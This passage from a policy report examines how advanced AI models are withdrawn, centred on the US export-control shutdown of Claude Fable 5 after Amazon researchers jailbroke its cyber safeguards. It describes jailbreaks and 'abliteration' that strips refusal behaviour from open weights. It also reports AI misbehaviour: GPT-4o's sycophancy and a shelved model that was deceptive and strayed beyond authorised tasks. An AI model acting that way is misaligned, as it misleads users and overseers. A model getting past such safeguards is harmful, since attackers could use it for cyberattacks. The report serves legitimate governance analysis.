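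The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could keep a model off the market without proving that it was dangerous. Researchers could still discover hazards after a model was approved, so a licensing law would also need rules for withdrawing approval.

### Federal reviews before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It established voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, 2026). *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) says the order asked developers to submit models for a 30-day review.

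Thirty days is short for a thorough evaluation. Charnock and colleagues estimate that white-box tests alone would take nearly all of that time, leaving little to repair a safeguard and test it again.

*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports that many companies had agreed to show their models to the government early, though no law required it. By December the reviews seemed less voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

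An informal review can begin without waiting for Congress, and officials can adapt it as models change. But a developer that disagrees with the result has no hearing like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and the public may never learn what evidence the officials had. Because the review takes place before release, it also provides no guidance for a developer if a researcher writes six months later to report a hazardous capability.

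### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China imposes the most direct duty to stop. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider finds a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the customer or restrict, suspend or end that customer's access, keep records and report the matter.

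The Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to offer a service, including through an interface for other software. The software company with the office assistant would therefore have its own duties in China. It would have to act in response to unlawful output or use, not a hazardous capability. If the attack code the researcher obtained was unlawful content, a single successful test could be enough to require action. But the provider could meet its duty by blocking that content and retraining the model, without withdrawing the whole service. The authorities can order a suspension if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

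South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large AI systems throughout their life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The threshold for a very large system is 10^26 operations, the same as in California. Companies must give the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the article does not expressly require them to withdraw a system found to be hazardous.

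The Korean ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. For a large developer, that order would matter far more than the fine for disobeying it, which is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators rather than a general AI law, following the government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require companies to act on dangerous consumer products and notify the authorities, but they were written for goods. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new safety rules for products, which it defines as tangible items, so a chatbot in a browser probably falls outside it. AISI is not a regulator, so it can tell a developer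 about an alarming result or publish it, but cannot order the model's withdrawal.

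## What happened when the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5, and officials thought this made the model a threat to national security. Anthropic and many outside experts thought the finding was minor. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, so it did not have to publish its reasons or hold a hearing. It lifted the controls 18 days later.

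### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public, with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing software.

The US and UK governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. The most detailed account of the days that followed, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, relies largely on unnamed sources. One source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

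- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- Thursday 11 June, evening: Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report, according to unnamed sources. At least five other companies contact officials that evening or the next morning.
- Friday 12 June, early: Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, an unnamed official told Axios.
- Friday, 1 pm in Washington: The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. This comes from an unnamed source at Anthropic.
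- Friday, 5:21 pm: Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. A US official, also unnamed, confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
- Friday, 9:59 pm: The software developer Willison (2026), whose computer has been sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute, gets an error instead of a reply.
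- Friday 26 June: Lutnick lets Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stays offline.
- Tuesday 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- Wednesday 1 July: Fable 5 returns for users worldwide.

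If Axios's sources are right, only about a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown. By comparison, a company that suspects a fault in a household product such as a toaster normally gets ten working days to investigate.

### Why did everyone lose access?

Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

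American citizens could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago needed a licence and an American on holiday in Paris did not. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

That included customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the controls could apply even if a foreign national never logged in to the model, because an internal tool or automated agent might send it requests on their behalf. The firm advised businesses to look for every product that could call the models, including software that automatically switches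 to the newest version.

Withdrawing an older model might have been much more disruptive. The security expert Alex Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that few companies had had time to build Fable 5 into critical systems. He expected that withdrawing the established model Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world.

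### What had Amazon found?

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and what happened next.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest on-the-record account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort after the company refused.

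A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic did not mention being asked to do either in its two public statements about the order. On the day of the shutdown, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have asked Anthropic to act without showing it enough evidence to judge whether it should.

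Anthropic later tried to reproduce the finding with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic's results are right, that particular output added almost no risk.

But officials may have worried more about the failed safeguard than about the output it let through. Even a jailbreak that produces harmless output could mean that more dangerous capabilities are exposed. Fable 5's filters restricted a model that Anthropic itself called better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were imminent.

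Anthropic replied that the researchers had not come close to the model's dangerous abilities. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and the company said that Amazon's technique had got only requests of this kind past them. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wanted its model back, so these claims carry less weight than they would from an independent source.

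There was also some evidence that the filters could fail more seriously. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, automated tasks within days. Anthropic had never promised perfect safeguards, and the government had been able to review the model with that weakness in mind.

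In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave another account. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the department. On Axios' timeline, CAISI would have had less than a day to evaluate Amazon's finding. If Kessler meant an earlier review of the whole model, it is unclear why the government let the release go ahead.

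### What outside experts thought

Few outside experts defended the order, although some took the government's concern seriously. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the model had done what defenders need AI models to do.

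Stamos organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the government to reverse the order. He thought Mythos 5 was probably the best model for finding flaws, and especially good at writing working attacks. But he told Hendrix that Amazon had not claimed to have made Fable 5 show the ability he thought worth controlling, which was searching a huge body of code for hours and then building a complete attack.

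The law professor Théodore Christakis was more open to the government's view. He wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be misguided or disproportionate. CNAS, a national security think tank, said that the jailbreak's severity was contested and that the government needed a standing process to reproduce such findings and test them on other models. If that process had existed in June, officials could have learned within hours or days whether weaker models produced the same result.

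Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government gave a technical reason for singling out Anthropic. An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not as dangerous as Mythos.

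### Amazon's three roles

Amazon, whose test report set off the dispute, was also a major investor in Anthropic and hosted its models. Stamos saw nothing wrong with the testing itself, because a company that runs another developer's model on its own servers shares responsibility for the model's security.

Amazon's financial stake in the developer makes its motives hard to judge. Amazon stood to lose money if the developer's main product was withdrawn, so it had a reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more credible. But it may also have had commercial reasons to be cautious about a model on its cloud. Under the EU's code of practice, a company with a financial stake in the developer would not count as an independent evaluator.

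Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

### How export control law reached a chatbot

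The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology that foreign armed forces or intelligence services could use. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

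Bloomberg made Lutnick's letter public on 16 June. In it, he relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

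It is doubtful whether these powers cover customers of a hosted model, for three reasons.

**The model may not be "technology".** Export rules define technology as information that people need to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests the model's answers might qualify if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks, but the order restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

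**Using a model may not be an "export".** Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights or source code. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

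The Commerce Department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the argument would succeed. People can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export.

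The order required a licence for every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities were a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify such a broad requirement.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

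### How the order differed from a recall

A recall of household goods under the Consumer Product Safety Act gives companies much more protection.

| | Recall ordered by the CPSC | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The Commission publishes its decision and reasons. | Lutnick wrote privately and did not explain why the controls were necessary. |
| Evidential threshold | The product more likely than not presents a substantial hazard. | The department sees an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. |
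| Hearing | The Commission must offer one before it orders the recall. | The order took effect without one. |
| Appeal | A federal court can review the decision. | The Act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review, but a court can still consider whether the department exceeded its powers. |
| Way back to the market | The order sets out what the company must do. | The controls applied "until further notice". |

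Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule is at issue and what it has to repair. Anthropic had no written standard to meet, so even a company eager to comply would have had to guess how.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard of evidence he had used and what facts the order was based on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access. They asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and consultation between agencies that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no review by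 other agencies and that the law did not require one. Two of the four members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills in July that would give the government explicit powers to stop a model.

Speed is the best argument for an "is informed" letter. If a jailbreak really gave thousands of people a cyber weapon, a hearing that took weeks would be useless. But urgency does not explain why the department withheld its evidence from Anthropic, which was best placed to fix the safeguard.

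### The terms of return

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

To bring back Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. More harmless requests are now blocked too, particularly during routine coding and debugging. Those affected include defenders who use the model to repair their own software, some of whom had already complained that its safeguards were too strict.

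According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted its order. CAISI may have learned this only after the shutdown, in which case a brief pause for testing would have been easier to justify than controls with no end date.

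Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so they can test both before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

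Lutnick described the deal more broadly. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models too. Rinehart argues that developers are still nominally free to release models, but in practice must satisfy standards that officials set in secret.

Other developers have reason to worry. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for reviewing models before release. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models in August but decided not to publish it, so developers can't look up what result would cause the government to withdraw a model.

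A later test suggests that Fable 5's safeguards compared well with its rivals'. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, the non-profit FAR.AI reported that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran the test after Anthropic had added the new filter, so the result is only indirect evidence about the version that the government had withdrawn.

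### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe the severity of Amazon's finding. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

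| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does the jailbreak add to the tools attackers already have? | It significantly speeds up the work of experts. |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | The same technique works on many different tasks. |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It works on the first or second try. |
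| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public. |

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer cannot quickly repair the safeguard, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

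By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score zero or very low on capability gain. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic helped write the scale after arguing that weaker models could do the same. Capability gain is still a sensible basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but it works less well as a warning, because a harmless output may score zero even if the technique behind it could later lead to a harmful one. The government seems to have feared this.

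CNAS proposed a different scale in June. It rates a jailbreak by how many subjects it works on, how dangerous the resulting information is, how many people could use the technique, and whether it works for only a single reply or throughout a long automated task. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, to make the assessment. It also wants the government to match its response to the risk, from a repair to cutting off public access.

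The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has since taken up the idea of a common scale. In November it proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four. The proposal is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

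The researcher who wrote about the office assistant could use such a scale to explain the finding, but even a high score might not get the safeguard fixed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee that they will act.

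## How is an AI model withdrawn in practice?

A developer that accepts an outsider's finding can usually respond less drastically than Anthropic did when it shut Fable 5 down for everyone. It can tighten a filter, cut off certain users or go back to an earlier version of the model, often within a day. These measures work only while the developer controls the servers that run the model, so they don't affect copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

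### From a tighter filter to deletion

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found very little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model already in use. It adapted the routine of cybersecurity teams, who prepare for an incident, watch for one, respond to it, and then restore service and review what went wrong. For the response, it listed 20 measures that developers can combine, from blocking one user to destroying the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made these measures part of a wider security plan and added that a developer needs thresholds for using them, as well as continuous logging and monitoring.

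The table applies the main measures to the office assistant. The speeds are rough.

| Measure | Who can take it | How fast | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filter | The developer, or a host or app maker that adds its own filter | Minutes to adjust an existing filter, days or weeks to train a new one | The assistant refuses some harmless requests. |
| Limits on users | The developer, host or app maker, each for its own accounts | Minutes | Blocked customers lose the service, and a cap on requests slows everyone down. |
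| Limits on tools | The developer or app maker | Minutes to hours | Tasks fail if they need the tool, such as running code or browsing the web. |
| Return to an earlier version | The developer, or a host or app maker that can still get the earlier version | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Newer features disappear, and app makers have to test their products again. |
| Suspension | The developer for everyone it serves, a host for its own service, an app maker for its own product | Less than five hours for Fable 5 | Products that rely on the model stop until it returns or they switch to another. |
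| Full shutdown | The same companies | As fast as a suspension | Those products need a permanent replacement. |
| Deletion of the weights | Every company that holds a copy | Hours or days, including backups | Nobody can restore the model or study what went wrong. |

Even a mild measure can make the model worse at ordinary work. For example, if the developer reduced the amount of text the model could take in at once, it would struggle to search a large program for flaws, but also to summarise a long report.

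A company can easily block an attacker only if it knows which account the attacker uses. When a software company builds an assistant on a developer's model, the attacker is a user of the software company, not a direct customer of the developer. Unless the two companies share data, the developer may have to choose between cutting off the whole assistant and letting the attacker keep using it.

In a serious case, the developer can restrict the model to approved customers, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a hypothetical case. Attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a more capable model. The developer of the more capable model considers keeping trusted customers online but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

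Switching off the servers stops a model as completely as deleting its weights does, and the developer can still repair the model later, so deletion is rarely a sensible first step. Deletion makes more sense if the developer never intends to use the model again and fears that someone might steal it.

### Preparing for a shutdown

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. They recommend that developers agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose work is critical to safety. These customers might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should also allow the developer to restrict the model, so that customers can't treat an emergency restriction as a breach.

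In one example, evidence emerges that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and moves most users to the previous generation of the model, while customers with safety-critical uses keep the current one. The developer lifts the restriction once it has fixed the problem.

A company also has to decide who may order a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. Amazon has a similar system that lets customer support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. An AI company could give its safety staff that power. This would prevent a sales manager from delaying a shutdown, but it would lead to some unnecessary shutdowns. Staff may be too slow to respond to very fast failures, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating some responses.

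Shutdowns may become rarer as more products depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Meta withdrew Galactica, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a widely used model, because customers whose products break may move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions.

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

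In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each user's messages, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid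 causing new faults.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it released the model. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

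Going back to the previous version worked because it did not have the fault to the same degree. This would help less with the office assistant if the previous model could also write attack code, so the developer would have to try the researcher's requests on that model before switching.

### Google's removal of Gemma

On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google about Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google was vague about its reasons, but Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, writes that the removal appears to be connected to the letter.

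Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Gemma stayed available to developers through an API after Google removed it from a public website. Google said it had not meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. On that view, the removal was a reasonable remedy because it kept casual users away from a tool built for programmers.

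Blackburn disagreed in a second letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that developers had put it into hundreds of applications. Removing it from AI Studio did not affect the downloaded copies. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could shut down only the models on its own servers.

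### Copies and altered models

People can also make new copies once they hear that a model will be removed. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short period before removal, and users organised an archive. More than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice gives customers of a hosted model time to find a replacement, but with open weights it also gives people time to save the files.

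Many more copies were already in circulation. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people. The large majority were on Civitai, where users had downloaded them more than 15 million times since November 2022.

Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. One technique, "abliteration", removes the part of a model that makes it refuse requests. It builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

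Strengthening a model's safeguards may gain its developer little time, as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 shows. In August 2026 its developer, Z.ai, warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws and said it would therefore delay publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote successful exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. By early October an altered version advertised for offensive hacking had appeared on Hugging Face, and other altered versions were still there in November.

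Some makers of these tools say they have legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but distinguished this from offering altered models to everyone. His point supports removing altered models from repositories even though copies survive, because removal still stops people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere.

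Open-weight models also affect how much withdrawing a closed model achieves. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models undermines efforts to restrict closed ones. Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute partly support this. It put closed models' lead at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Withdrawing a closed model therefore gives defenders less time than it would have a year earlier.

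### What a host can still do

Suppose the office assistant's model has open weights, and the researcher sends the letter to a repository that offers the weights for download. The repository has four options, and each reaches different people.

A repository can delist the model file, which prevents new downloads from that page. It also has to look for renamed copies and altered versions, or the same model will remain available under another name.

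In March 2026 a security researcher reported a file on Hugging Face that was disguised as the Chinese model Qwen2 but contained malicious software. The file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it after the report (*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, 2026). Removing the file was an easier decision than withdrawing a model with a hazardous capability, because nobody had a good reason to want the file.

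A hosting platform can add a warning. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a malicious file that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but left available. Such a warning protects people who would otherwise open the file by mistake. But if a model writes attack code, the same warning could attract people who want to use it for that.

A repository may be able to notify the people who downloaded a model if they had to log in or accept conditions first. An app maker that received a notice could add a filter or change models. But the repository can't reach people who got their copy from someone else, and an attacker would ignore the notice.

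**A repository can refuse to run the model.** Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets people use hosted tools in a web browser without downloading anything. A repository that runs a tool this way can switch it off for everyone, just as a developer can switch off a model on its own servers.

A hosting platform can have difficulty finding the tools it needs to switch off. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces and found that seven readily produced sexual images of a person without consent. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output. Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face about these findings in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She noted that the company had reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

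A host could test the tools instead of reading every user's requests. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically checks whether a tool can produce such images, according to its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Screening for hacking ability would be harder because the host would have to check whether the generated code works, and defenders want some of the same abilities.

Hugging Face has removed models after outsiders complained, but not consistently. In 2025 journalists at 404 Media and Transformer found hundreds of tools on the site for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and the company took down some of them. A year later it still hosted many others, as well as tools aimed at politicians, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. All of these tools broke the company's content policy.

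The policy also forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face took down the altered GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking in October 2026, but left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the two models differently. If removal depended on the advertised purpose, an uploader could avoid it by choosing a blander name.

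### Holding a model back

A developer that finds a hazard before releasing a model has fewer people to consider when withdrawing it. Chmura (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release. Anthropic would therefore have known whom to contact if it had needed to restrict the model further.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI lost time and money, but no customer's product stopped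 working because the model had not been released.

A developer can justify delaying a release on weaker evidence than withdrawing a model, because a delay breaks nothing that customers already use. The case for delay is stronger for open-weight models, because the developer loses full control once the weights are released. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) call for the US government to develop tests for open models on the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards. They warn that few highly capable open models might pass, and that without agreed tests officials may simply ban such releases.

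### What developers promise

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to those risks. METR compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. The most important difference for withdrawals is whether a company says it will take a specific action or leaves itself a choice.

| Company | Operative words | What they commit the company to |
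|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We do not deploy" models with a "High" capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | A firm rule on release, though OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| Anthropic | A capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections" | Stronger safeguards once a model crosses the threshold |
| Meta | "we will stop development" if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | A firm promise, but only after Meta decides that no safeguard would work |
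| Amazon | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | A promise to act, with the choice of action left open |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" | A statement of intent |

Nine of the 12 frameworks, including all five in the table, contain conditions for halting deployment. METR describes these as commitments to stop deploying a model if a dangerous capability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready. They apply most clearly to a planned release. A company could argue that a model its customers already use has been deployed, so there is nothing left to halt. Deployment could also be read as continuing while the company hosts the model, because the model supplies new answers every day.

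Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR compared, addressed this more directly. If Anthropic could provide neither the required safeguards nor adequate temporary ones, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The researcher's letter might not lead to withdrawal, since Anthropic would first decide whether a new filter was enough.

OpenAI's rule is more open to dispute because it sets conditions for releasing a model but does not expressly require OpenAI to withdraw one. Still, if a jailbreak shows that a filter does not work, OpenAI can hardly claim that the filter sufficiently minimises the risk.

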